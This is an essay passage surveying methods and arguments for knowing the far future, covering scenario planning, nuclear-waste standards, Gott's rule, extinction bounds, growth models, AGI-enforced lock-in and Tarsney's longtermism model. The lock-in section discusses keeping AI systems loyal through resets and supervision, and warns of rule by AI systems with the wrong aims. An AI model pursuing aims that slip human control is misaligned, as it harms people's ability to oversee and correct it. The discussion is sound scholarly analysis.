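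A study could pass all these tests even if none of its scenarios resembles what happens. Good storytelling makes this easy to forget. Each detail a writer adds makes a scenario more vivid, but it can lower the scenario's probability and never raise it. A story with ten developments, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance of happening in full.

Experts make this mistake too. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a study of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The first group's estimates averaged 0.14% and the second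 group's 0.47%, although an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

Scenario writers can fairly reply that they never claimed their stories were probable, but readers may still treat them as forecasts, especially when a story is as precisely dated as the AI 2027 scenario. Scenarios still need some detail. The planners needed it to learn that salt deposits attract drillers, though the name of the king was unnecessary. A sensible rule is to include only the details that affect the decision.

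### Letting the subject set the time scale

Virmajoki's essay *Time and Possibility* collects futurists' reasons for their usual horizon of five to fifty years. They say that too little can change in under five years to be interesting, and that beyond fifty years clients lose interest, forecasting becomes harder and audiences think they are hearing science fiction. He thinks researchers should first decide what kind of possibility would satisfy them, then find out how far they can track it and choose the time scale accordingly, whereas they usually fix a date first and ask what is possible by then.

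Virmajoki directs this argument against the futures cone, a popular diagram in which nested cones of probable, plausible and possible futures widen with distance from the present. The diagram implies that some futures are plausible at any distance. Virmajoki replies that we eventually run out of credible assumptions, and beyond that point we can't call any future plausible. He also doubts that possibilities must multiply with time, since a catastrophe could narrow the cone to a line. A defender could answer that the cone depicts what could happen, whether or not anyone can identify it. That would meet his first objection, but then nobody would know how wide to draw the cone.

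His main example is the Future Circular Collider, a proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He thinks it more plausible than not that someone will build it, though this would take decades. If governments dropped the plan, physicists could switch to other experiments almost at once. So the more plausible future is also the more distant. He finds no outcome plausible beyond the collider's construction, because the experiments would test the theories we would use to judge what is plausible.

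At a million years, his advice leads to different conclusions for different subjects. Geologists can track some rock formations over that period, but nobody can track a state or a language over even a hundredth of it. The fuel planners' method would also lose most of its power, because they based all four deletions on how people have organised research, records and drilling so far. Those grounds are reasonable over 300 years, apart from the mistake about drilling, but not over a million, so all 27 combinations would have to be restored. Only logic and physical law could still exclude anything.

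Virmajoki also argues that we lose the ability to identify desirable futures as we look further ahead, because we can call a future desirable only if we can follow how values, and the facts relevant to them, will change. This would be a problem for longtermists. Their best reply is the premise of Greaves and colleagues that suffering is equally bad whenever it occurs, which doesn't depend on how opinions develop. This reply works well for torture but helps much less in deciding whether a civilisation with unfamiliar minds and customs is a success.

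### Futures that nobody has thought of

In *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future*, Virmajoki (2022) argues from the history of science that scenario writers often can't think of the futures that matter, although they assume that enough imagination will let them. He starts from the philosopher Kyle Stanford's observation that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory as the only good explanation of their evidence, when the same evidence supported a radically different theory that nobody had yet conceived. For example, physicists accepted Newton's mechanics on evidence that fitted Einstein's equally well.

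The philosopher Stathis Psillos objects that modern theories have passed much harder tests than earlier ones and leave less room for surprises. Stanford answers that today's scientists may be worse than earlier scientists at exploring radical alternatives, because funding and specialisation make it risky to challenge accepted theories.

Luca Tambolo's work on imaginary histories of science raises a different difficulty. A historian who asks how physics might have developed differently judges whether each step is plausible by using actual physics, so her imaginary history drifts back towards the real one. Virmajoki thinks the same happens with scenarios, because their writers judge plausibility by what they now believe can vary. That would help explain why scenario studies stay so close to current trends.

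Sceptics can also refuse to believe in an alternative until someone produces it. In the philosophy of science, this is the "put-up-or-shut-up" argument, on which anyone who says that a different but equally successful physics was possible should produce one. Applied to the future, it would mean that we can prove a future possible only by bringing it about. Virmajoki considers this too strong a demand, but he admits that who people think should bear the burden of proof depends on how open they already thought the world was.

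The step from science to society is an analogy, and he acknowledges that unconceived alternatives may have different causes and consequences in different fields. Still, it would be strange if people could foresee every way of organising a society when they could not foresee relativity. It follows that nobody can certify a set of scenarios as complete. Planners can partly protect themselves by describing scenarios by their effects rather than by their causes. For example, "the guards leave the store" covers war, bankruptcy, a new religion and causes that nobody has imagined. Planners can test a surface store against that scenario without knowing which cause will be responsible.

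### Civilisation over a billion years

The most ambitious exploratory study of the far future is probably *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), by Seth Baum, Stuart Armstrong, Timoteus Ekenstedt and colleagues. They define a trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the entire time it could exist, and distinguish four types. In status quo trajectories, civilisation stays broadly as it is now. In catastrophe trajectories, one or more events do it great harm, and the survivors may or may not recover. In technological transformation trajectories, radical inventions put it on a different course, and in astronomical trajectories, it spreads beyond the Earth.

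Baum and colleagues conclude that the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future and that several trajectories of the other types appear possible. This is a respectable result by the tests for scenarios, because the set is broad and readers can see where each claim comes from. The types overlap, since a new technology might cause a catastrophe or carry people into space, but that matters little if the purpose is to avoid missing anything large.

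The argument that the status quo cannot last is strongest where it rests on astronomy. The Sun is slowly growing brighter and will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, so a civilisation that stays here and changes nothing will end. Over the next million years, though, the Sun will brighten by only about a hundredth of one percent. On that timescale, the argument depends on the claim that something big is bound to happen in so long a period. That claim is hard to doubt, but we can't infer from it what will happen.

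The study also concludes that some present actions may affect the long-term trajectory, and that whether to take them depends on facts and ethics. A government choosing between asteroid defence and food stores for survivors would want to know how much each changes the chances of the different trajectories. A catalogue of possible trajectories cannot provide those estimates, though it helps the government notice the options.

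### Buried waste and stipulated drillers

Regulators of nuclear waste cannot stop at exploring possible futures, because they must approve or refuse a repository. Spent fuel remains dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and Germany's law on choosing a site requires the best possible safety for a million years.

*Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), a US National Research Council report on a proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, found that the geology there was stable enough for analysts to assess most physical aspects of the repository's performance for about a million years. It saw no scientific reason to limit the assessment to 10,000 years. But it found no scientific basis for estimating how likely people were to break into the repository, even over 10,000 years. It recommended that regulators instead specify a typical intrusion, such as a single borehole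 through a waste container, and assess how well the repository would withstand it.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at first set a dose limit that covered only 10,000 years. In 2004 a federal court struck that limit down for departing from the Council's advice, and in 2008 the agency extended the period to a million years. Its rule caps the dose from the undisturbed repository at 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that. Americans receive roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

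Under the rule, analysts calculate the dose to a hypothetical person who lives near the site, drinks two litres of local groundwater a day and eats what people in Amargosa Valley, a nearby farming community, eat now. They must vary the geology, the water flow and the climate, but must assume that society, human biology and the state of knowledge and technology do not change. They must also consider a case in which someone drilling for water goes through a corroded container without noticing and leaves the hole badly sealed.

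Surely nobody at the agency believed that technology would stand still for a million years. The assumption lets engineers replace a question they cannot answer, how much radiation people will receive, with one they can, how well this rock and these containers would protect people like us. The answer is a conditional prediction in Popper's sense. The case also fits Virmajoki's advice, since the regulators track the rock for as long as they can and do not claim to track the people.

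The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico stores waste from the US nuclear weapons programme in a bed of salt. Around 1990, Sandia National Laboratories asked four teams of experts to imagine the next 10,000 years there and estimate the chance that someone would accidentally drill into the waste. The leading futurists Wendell Bell and Theodore Gordon served on one of the teams. The EPA's 1996 criteria instead required analysts to assume that deep drilling in the surrounding basin would continue at the rate of the previous hundred years.

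In the first application, in 1996, that gave about 47 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. By the 2019 application, oil companies had learned to drill profitably in shale, and the figure was about 99. Doubling in 23 years counts against it as a forecast, but it was still useful for testing the repository, as engineers test a bridge with more lorries than they expect it to carry. The test has to be severe enough, however, and deciding how severe requires some opinion about what people might do.

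This approach gives longtermists only part of what they need. It can show that one site would protect people better than another if someone drilled. To calculate the expected number of lives the better site would save, they would also need the probability that someone will drill, which the National Research Council said nobody could supply.

### Whose future it is

Most of these studies treat humanity as a single planner, and the philosopher Martin Böhnert objects to this. His *Whose future?* (2025) criticizes writing on long-term governance, the attempt to manage problems, such as nuclear waste, whose causes, remedies and effects lie far apart in time. People who write about it say what "we" know, what "we" must cope with and what "we" may lose. Böhnert points out that for many Native Americans, the apocalypse that others fear has already happened. Twigger Holroyd, Eden and other design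 researchers make a similar complaint about the futures cone, which represents diverse human experiences as a single point called "the present".

Böhnert does not think that including more people will fix this. He relies on Ludwik Fleck, who argued in the early twentieth century that every community of researchers trains its members in a "thought style", which directs them to some problems and makes others seem irrelevant. Newcomers who must use the community's terms cannot easily change which problems it considers relevant. Böhnert's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose critics say that it marginalises Indigenous knowledge and often involves local communities only symbolically.

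Yucca Mountain illustrates his point better. The Western Shoshone claim the land under an 1863 treaty. The rule specifies only a person with the diet of Amargosa Valley, but someone who hunted and gathered food on the land would take in radiation by different routes.

Dirk Scheer and colleagues, whose account of long-term governance Böhnert criticises, already call for wide deliberation, and he answers that deliberation alone tends to reproduce the dominant view. A better reply to Böhnert is that the exploratory method can accommodate much of his objection. Analysts could add a hunter to the assessment and calculate her dose, which would leave them better informed. He asks too much, though, when he wants researchers to evaluate their claims by how inclusive they are. Consulting more people is a good way to find missing scenarios, but a group that included everyone could still be wrong about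 how fast a container corrodes.

His argument is stronger on who decides what risk is acceptable, because no calculation can settle that. Finland partly answered the question by giving a veto to Eurajoki, the municipality chosen for its repository, whose council voted 20 to 7 in favour in 2000. Nobody can ask the people who will live there in 10,000 years, but leaving the fuel on the surface would also be a decision made without them.

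## The view that limits, trends and stable states make parts of the far future knowable

The regulators at Yucca Mountain decided they could predict how rock would behave over a million years, but not how people would. Some researchers are more hopeful about people. They agree that nobody can predict particular events centuries ahead, but they think we can learn something about the far future from the laws of physics, humanity's record of survival, the history of economic growth, and the possibility that some future institutions will be very hard to change.

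### What physics permits and forbids

Nothing travels faster than light, so nobody who leaves the Earth now can be more than 974 light years away in the year 3000. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so people will not have settled most of it by then. No war, election or invention can change this unless physicists are wrong about relativity.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, uses physics to work out what people will be able to do, a method he calls exploratory engineering. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that exploratory engineers design a product to learn what a future manufacturer could make, whereas ordinary engineers design one in order to make it. Exploratory engineers assume only known physical laws, ignore whether anyone can yet produce the parts, and calculate whether the machine would work. They can leave wide margins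 for error because the design doesn't have to be cheap. A sound design sets a lower bound on what later engineers could do, since they may find something better.

Drexler's favourite example is the rocket. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he points out that people understood the physics of rockets in the early twentieth century, when nobody had the metalworking or expertise to build a large one. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, had published the key equation in 1903:

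Δ*v* = *v*<sub>e</sub> × ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>)

Here Δ*v* is the speed a rocket can gain, *v*<sub>e</sub> is the speed of its exhaust, *m*<sub>0</sub> is its mass at launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> is its mass when the fuel runs out. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. Hydrogen burning in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh 8.5 times as much at launch as at the end, which is difficult but possible. With gunpowder, whose exhaust reaches about 1 kilometre per second, the ratio would be about 12,000. A careful reader in 1903 could therefore have known that liquid fuel might take people into space and that gunpowder would not, but not that the Soviet Union would exist or would launch the first satellite.

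Popper's point that nobody can foresee discoveries does little to weaken a claim that something is possible, such as the claim that a hydrogen rocket can reach orbit, because new discoveries usually add to what engineers can do. Claims about upper limits, such as the claim that nothing can travel faster than light, are less secure because they must hold for every device anyone might ever invent, not just one.

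The calculation can still leave something out. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler argued that machines could build large objects with every atom in its intended place. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson praises the book's courage and breadth and quotes Drexler's description of his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". Thirty years after the book appeared, Clarke and Whittlestone reported that nobody had developed such manufacturing and that it was unclear whether anyone could. Because Drexler claimed only that the technology was possible, the delay doesn't refute him, and critics can prove him wrong only by finding a mistake in his physics or his designs.

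A technology can also be possible without anyone wanting to build it. In the 1950s, American engineers designed a spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions, but nobody has built one. Drexler has argued that forecasts for this century wrongly assume that industrial technology will stay dominant. He may be right that we should take the alternatives seriously, but we can't use exploratory engineering to predict which of them people will choose.

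### How long humanity has lasted

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its age alone. Gott (1993) starts by assuming that there is nothing special about the moment at which you observe it. You are then equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime, so there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95%. If 97.5% of the lifetime has passed, the remaining 2.5% is 1/39 as long as the past. If only 2.5% has passed, the future will be 39 times as long. So with 95% confidence,

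*t*<sub>past</sub>/39 < *t*<sub>future</sub> < 39 × *t*<sub>past</sub>.

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, which gives our species between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more. J. Richard Gott III said in a PBS interview that this fits what we know of similar species, since mammal species last two million years on average and the Neanderthals lasted 300,000.

The same assumption gives the chance that something will last at least *Y* times as long again as it already has, which is 1/(1 + *Y*). We can use this to calculate the chance of lasting until the year 3000, but the answer depends heavily on what we take to be lasting:

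| What has lasted | Age in years | 95% interval for remaining years | Chance of lasting to 3000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 51,000 to 78 million | 99.95% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million | 99.5% |
| Writing | 5,000 | 130 to 195,000 | 84% |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 2 to 3,200 | 8% |

The last row is not an estimate of when humans will go extinct, because nuclear weapons might disappear if governments disarm. But if the question is how long a species survives once it can destroy itself, the relevant age is 81 years. Gott's rule gives no way to choose between that age and 200,000 years, which is the reference-class problem.

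The physicist Carlton Caves thinks the rule fails for a more basic reason. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he describes how in 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs whose owners worked or studied in his department. Six of the dogs were over ten years old, and by Gott's rule each of the six had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would not, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, and Gott declined. All six had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

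Gott's reasoning works for a dog of unknown age, because a randomly chosen dog is as likely to be in the first half of its life as in the second. Once you know that the dog is twelve, you need to know how long dogs live. If Π(*t*) is the share of such things that last at least *t* years, the chance that one of age *t*<sub>past</sub> lasts another *Y* × *t*<sub>past</sub> years is

Π((1 + *Y*) × *t*<sub>past</sub>) / Π(*t*<sub>past</sub>).

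This equals Gott's 1/(1 + *Y*) if Π(*t*) is proportional to 1/*t*, which means that half of the things that reach any given age also reach twice that age. Caves accepts the rule for things with no identifiable time scale, but dogs, baseball teams and most human institutions have such a scale.

In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports a test on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. His 95% interval succeeded for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided. This is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the leaders without regard to how long each had served. Caves agrees that the rule works for such a sample but denies that it works for a particular leader who took office yesterday.

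### The risk of natural extinction

Fossil records suggest that species face a roughly constant risk of extinction over time, which gives us a better starting point than Gott's rule. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that humanity faces a constant risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. If the annual rate is *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>. They then ask which values of *μ* would make our survival so far too unlikely to be plausible.

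If the rate of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower still. If we count the two million years of the genus *Homo*, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000. At a constant 1 in 87,000, the chance of natural extinction before the year 3000 is about 1.1%, and at 1 in 870,000 it is about 0.1%.

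Only survivors can examine such a record, so it might reflect luck rather than safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by adding a step, such as the development of language or science, that people must take before they can study their own history. In one model, this step happens at random, at a constant rate. Even if it would typically take many billions of years, the upper bounds rise by less than a factor of two. This is because people in a very dangerous world would have to take the step quickly or die out first, so the survivors would look back on a short history. Our long history is therefore evidence against a very dangerous world.

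This reply fails if the step always takes about 200,000 years, because everyone who could ask the question would then have a record at least that long, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed schedule implausible. Modern behaviour was widespread in Europe and western Asia by about 45,000 years ago, but there is evidence of art and advanced tools in parts of Africa from 164,000 years ago. Development could therefore happen at very different speeds, though these dates concern art and tools rather than the ability to date fossils.

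The bounds are also consistent with evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival. Even the highest estimate cited for the typical extinction rate of mammal species is about 1 in 560,000 a year, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may be more frequent, perhaps one every 17,000 years, but people seem able to survive them. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

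None of this covers dangers that our ancestors did not face, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk that year would still have been more than four times their most conservative bound. The one in a thousand is a supposition, but humanity's survival through 200,000 years without nuclear weapons can't show that it is too high. Nor can that survival show that an estimate of the risk from engineered diseases or advanced AI is too high. *Extinction of the human species* adds that further breakthroughs are likely to make even more devastating weapons possible, though to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live.

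The survival record is more useful for dangers that are partly natural. Someone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also claim that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times, and perhaps 870 times, as dangerous as it was for our ancestors. Gott's interval isn't restricted to natural causes, but it can't cover new technologies either, because the invention of nuclear weapons is the sort of information that Caves says we should use instead of Gott's rule.

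### Growth that keeps speeding up

Economic history is less reassuring than the fossil record. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, estimates the world's total output back to 10,000 BCE. It puts output at that time at $1.6 billion a year, from four million people living on about $400 each. By 2019 output was $73.6 trillion. It had doubled since 2000, while the earliest doublings took thousands of years.

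Roodman found that growth has tended to speed up as the economy has become larger, whereas under exponential growth every doubling would have taken the same time. On his fitted curve, output becomes infinite in 2047. It reaches $500 trillion in 2037, with ten years left, and about $31 quadrillion with one year left. Each tenfold cut in the remaining time thus multiplies output about sixtyfold, and each doubling takes roughly two-thirds as long as the last. Doubling times that shrink like this have a finite sum, just as 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … adds up to 3, so infinitely many doublings fit in before 2047.

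When Roodman let richer societies invest more in technology, growth in his model accelerated. For example, an economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. If people invest enough to double all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as many resources and better technology gets twice as much out of them. People then have four times as much to invest, so each input triples from two units to six, and output rises ninefold to 36. Standard models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate however rich people become.

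He also added random shocks, so that each run of the model gives a different history with its own booms and disasters. Some simulated economies take off thousands of years before others. When the model starts from the real economy of 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that an explosion never happens is 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. That last figure is a good reason not to take the model's probabilities at face value, because they allow for random shocks and imprecise estimates but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

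Roodman does not expect infinite output either. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues made a similar calculation for the world's population and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date it would become infinite. That is now five weeks away, and population growth has been slowing since 1968. In reality, inventions take time to spread, which is enough to keep output finite but would still allow enormous growth. The economy also uses up natural resources, and when Roodman added these to a version of the model, the explosion exhausted them and output collapsed. He takes the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could grow or shrink dramatically. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

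The model also fits history less well than it first appears to. When he fitted it only to data before 1820, actual output in that year was higher than in about 95% of the simulated futures. When he did the same for 1870 and 1913, actual output was again above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

An older account, from Hanson in 2000, fits those surprises somewhat better. It describes economic history as a series of periods of exponential growth, or modes, each with a steady doubling time. In round numbers, the economy doubled every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years with industry. Farming made growth about 280 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. If a fourth mode sped up growth by either factor, the economy would double every three weeks to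 three months. However, two speedups are very little evidence for a third, and the data for the hunting mode are mostly guesses about population.

Both models are more useful as warnings against assuming that growth will continue at its current rate. If output kept doubling every 19 years until 3000, it would become about 2,700 trillion times larger. It is hard to imagine what people would be buying, although this is not strictly physically impossible, because value is not the same thing as matter. Growth will therefore almost certainly slow down at some point, perhaps after a period of much faster growth. We can say with some confidence that this will happen within the next thousand years, but not when, or how rich people will be afterwards.

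### Institutions that could last for millions of years

The boldest claim about the far future is that people may soon be able to fix some of its features in place. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make this possible. They argue that an institution that used AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Like Drexler, they claim only that people could build such an institution, not that anyone will.

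Every government so far has changed or fallen, so anyone who predicts that an institution will last needs to explain what would be different. One problem has been that people garble instructions when they hand them down. Computers can avoid this by storing several copies and going with the majority. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong before the next check, the majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing, but an institution could also store an AI system that had thoroughly learned its founders' views and could judge cases they never considered.

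Governments have also depended on people, who grow old and have aims of their own. Bryan Caplan has argued that the succession of leaders was the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. So it may matter more that AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose disloyalty brings regimes down.

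AI systems might develop new aims as well, because they must keep learning to do their work. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested state, have systems with less exposure to new ideas supervise the others, and start up fresh copies of the original to decide difficult cases. If some argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could prevent them from encountering it. In the extreme, the institution could stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

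The remaining threats are disaster and attack. Copies kept around the world would protect the institution from local disasters, and AI systems with nuclear power could survive an asteroid winter that killed every crop. If the institution already dominated the world, it could have enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues think these arguments and the ones about storage are solid, but they are less sure that the systems would stay loyal. They think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years unless it met an alien civilisation.

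The weakest part of the argument is the loyalty of the AI systems. Tsiolkovsky worked from an equation that physicists could test, but nobody has a tested theory of how an AI system's aims change over decades, let alone a million years. Keeping many copies protects against random errors, because most copies are unlikely to fail in the same way at once, but it does not protect against a flaw that every copy shares. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the institution could use slow and costly methods to check its systems, since it would have no rivals to keep up with. They add that if nobody learns to control AGI, the likely result is rule by AI systems with the wrong aims, not a return to ordinary politics.

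Their argument also depends on one institution becoming dominant. This could happen if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up, but states have rarely agreed on anything so drastic. Alternatively, institutions with different values might all come to similar conclusions if they thought for long enough. In that case, only those that refused to think about philosophy could keep whatever values they started with. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls lock-in a weak point of his case and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

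More recent work looks for other ways the future could become fixed. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) responds to the objection that, extinction aside, the effects of our actions will fade over time. Forethought's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings and the design of new kinds of beings, as well as institutions enforced by AGI. MacAskill is not very confident that any of these will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth influencing. The list makes his case less dependent on a single world government, though some items could just as easily bring more change. Settlers around distant stars, for example, might preserve the values they left with or develop in thousands of different directions.

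Values could also become fixed without anyone planning it. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use mathematical models and simulations of societies in which people use AI frequently, and warn of lock-in when developers align AI with values that do not adapt. Suppose, for example, that people's average opinion moves a tenth of the way each year towards the advice of their AI systems, and that developers never update the advice. If a new moral idea shifted opinion away from that advice, half of the shift would disappear in less than seven years. If developers instead retrained the systems every year on current opinion, the advice would follow the change in opinion. This kind of lock-in is easier to reverse than lock-in by a world government, because developers could update their systems.

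### Harder decades, easier centuries

AI could make the next few decades unusually hard to predict and the centuries after them unusually easy, even though we usually expect forecasts to get worse over longer periods. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect enormous change if AI greatly speeds up research, but argue that the same technology could let regimes entrench themselves for an extremely long time. AI might give rulers permanently loyal supporters, or let countries make commitments that they could never revoke. Later centuries could then be easier to predict because these regimes and commitments would still be in place.

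Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in in terms of prediction. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run form was really uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Popper's argument might not apply to an institution that locked in such a feature if the institution also stopped people from learning anything new.

But this would mainly help forecasters who live after the lock-in. Greaves and colleagues make a comparison with a golf ball on a windy green. The ball is easy to find once it has dropped into a hole, but while it is still rolling, someone may be confident that it will end up in a hole without knowing which one. If there were a constant 0.1% chance each year of entering some permanent state, the chance of having entered one by 3000 would be about 62%. We couldn't infer from this whether that state would be a democracy, a tyranny or an empty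 planet.

Which features become fixed also matters. A regime that controlled every opinion would be the easiest to forecast, but among the worst to live under. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might resist all change except from a few accepted sources, such as voting and moral reflection. Someone who knew that such an institution would survive could predict how people would make their decisions in the year 3000, but not what they would decide.

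## The view that small predictable effects are enough

Longtermists can act without knowing exactly how the future will turn out, as long as they can slightly change the odds. Greaves and colleagues think that even a small change in the odds of a lasting outcome can be well worth its cost. Their example is an asteroid deflection system that would lower the chance of extinction this century by one in two million.

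Such an act helps future people only while its effects last. If the system saves humanity from an asteroid in 2090 and a plague kills everyone in 2600, it has extended humanity's survival by 510 years. Greaves and colleagues account for later disasters only by guessing that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), instead works out how an act's value depends on how fast later events erase its effects.

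### How a difference fades

Tarsney compares two ways for a philanthropist to spend $1 million. One is to buy vitamin A supplements for children in poor countries. At about $3,000 per life, this saves roughly 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to fund research on preventing pandemics that could cause extinction. He counts only the good the research does more than a thousand years from now.

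Let *p* be the amount by which the grant raises the chance that a civilisation exists a thousand years from now, and *v* the value of having one for a year. Two kinds of event can later erase the difference. Humanity may die out anyway, so that having saved it earlier no longer matters. Or, in a world where humanity had already died out, another intelligent species may evolve and build a civilisation of its own. If such events happen at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Adding up all future years gives the grant a value of

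*p* × *v* × ∫ *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> d*t* = *p* × *v* / *r*.

The difference lasts 1/*r* years on average, which is 100 years if *r* is 0.01 and 1,000 years if *r* is 0.001. A tenfold fall in *r* therefore makes the grant ten times as valuable, until *r* is so small that the end of the Earth's habitability limits how long the difference can last.

Tarsney calls this the steady state model, because humanity stays on the Earth and stops growing. In his cubic growth model, people start settling other stars a thousand years from now and spread in all directions at speed *s*. After *t* years they have filled a sphere of radius *st*. If there are *d* stars per cubic light year, and each settled star adds value *w* a year, settlement adds

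*p* × *w* × (4/3)π*ds*<sup>3</sup> × ∫ *t*<sup>3</sup>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> d*t* = *p* × *w* × (4/3)π*ds*<sup>3</sup> × 6/*r*<sup>4</sup>.

Integrating by parts three times gives the factors 3/*r*, 2/*r* and 1/*r*, and the remaining integral is another 1/*r*, so the value of settlement is proportional to 1/*r*⁴. A tenfold fall in *r* now makes settlement 10,000 times as valuable. A difference that lasts ten times as long gives settlers time to reach a thousand times as many stars, and each star counts for ten times as long.

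### How slow the fading must be

Tarsney mostly chooses figures that weaken the longtermist case. To estimate *p*, he supposes that if everyone worked only on survival for the next thousand years, they would raise humanity's chance of lasting that long by at least one percentage point. A million-dollar grant pays for 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the hours people will work in that time. He therefore assumes that the grant raises the chance by two trillionths of one percentage point, so *p* is 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. He also assumes that the Earth supports six billion healthy lives and the average settled star 300 million, and that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light.

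With the supplements worth 1, the grant is worth:

| *r* per year | Average duration | If humanity stays on Earth | If humanity settles the stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

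The last column grows 10,000-fold from row to row only in the middle of the table. This is because nearly all the value in the top row comes from the Earth, and in the bottom row the settlers fill the Milky Way after 1.3 million years and find few stars beyond it.

If humanity settles the stars, the grant beats the supplements when *r* is below 0.000135, or about one erasing event every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, *r* must be below 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney finds it plausible but far from certain that *r* is below the first threshold. The Earth-only threshold is extremely hard to meet, since another intelligent species might well evolve here in less than 83 million years.

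From humanity's survival so far, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that the rate of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. This limit meets the threshold if people settle the stars, but it is about a thousand times too high to guarantee success on Earth alone, and it leaves out the dangers that people have created. The astronomer Martin Rees once gave humanity an even chance of surviving this century, which implies a risk of about 0.7% a year. If that continued indefinitely, *r* would be fifty times too high even with settlement. David Thorstad has argued elsewhere that high estimates of present risk therefore weaken the longtermist case unless the risk later falls.

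Changing the other figures can raise the Earth-only threshold 500,000-fold. If *p* is one in ten billion and there is a hundred times as much value on Earth as today, the grant is the better option whenever *r* is below 0.006. It is hard to call either these figures or the original ones unreasonable, so the model does not settle which option a philanthropist should choose, though it does show what she would have to believe to choose the grant.

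Tarsney concludes that if *r* is about 0.00001, nearly all of the grant's value arrives within two million years, so longtermists may have little reason to think billions or trillions of years ahead. Tarsney also concludes that preventing extinction may be worth more than improving laws or values, because later people can easily repeal a reform, or adopt it themselves if we fail to. This comparison would change if lock-in made laws or values as hard to reverse as extinction.

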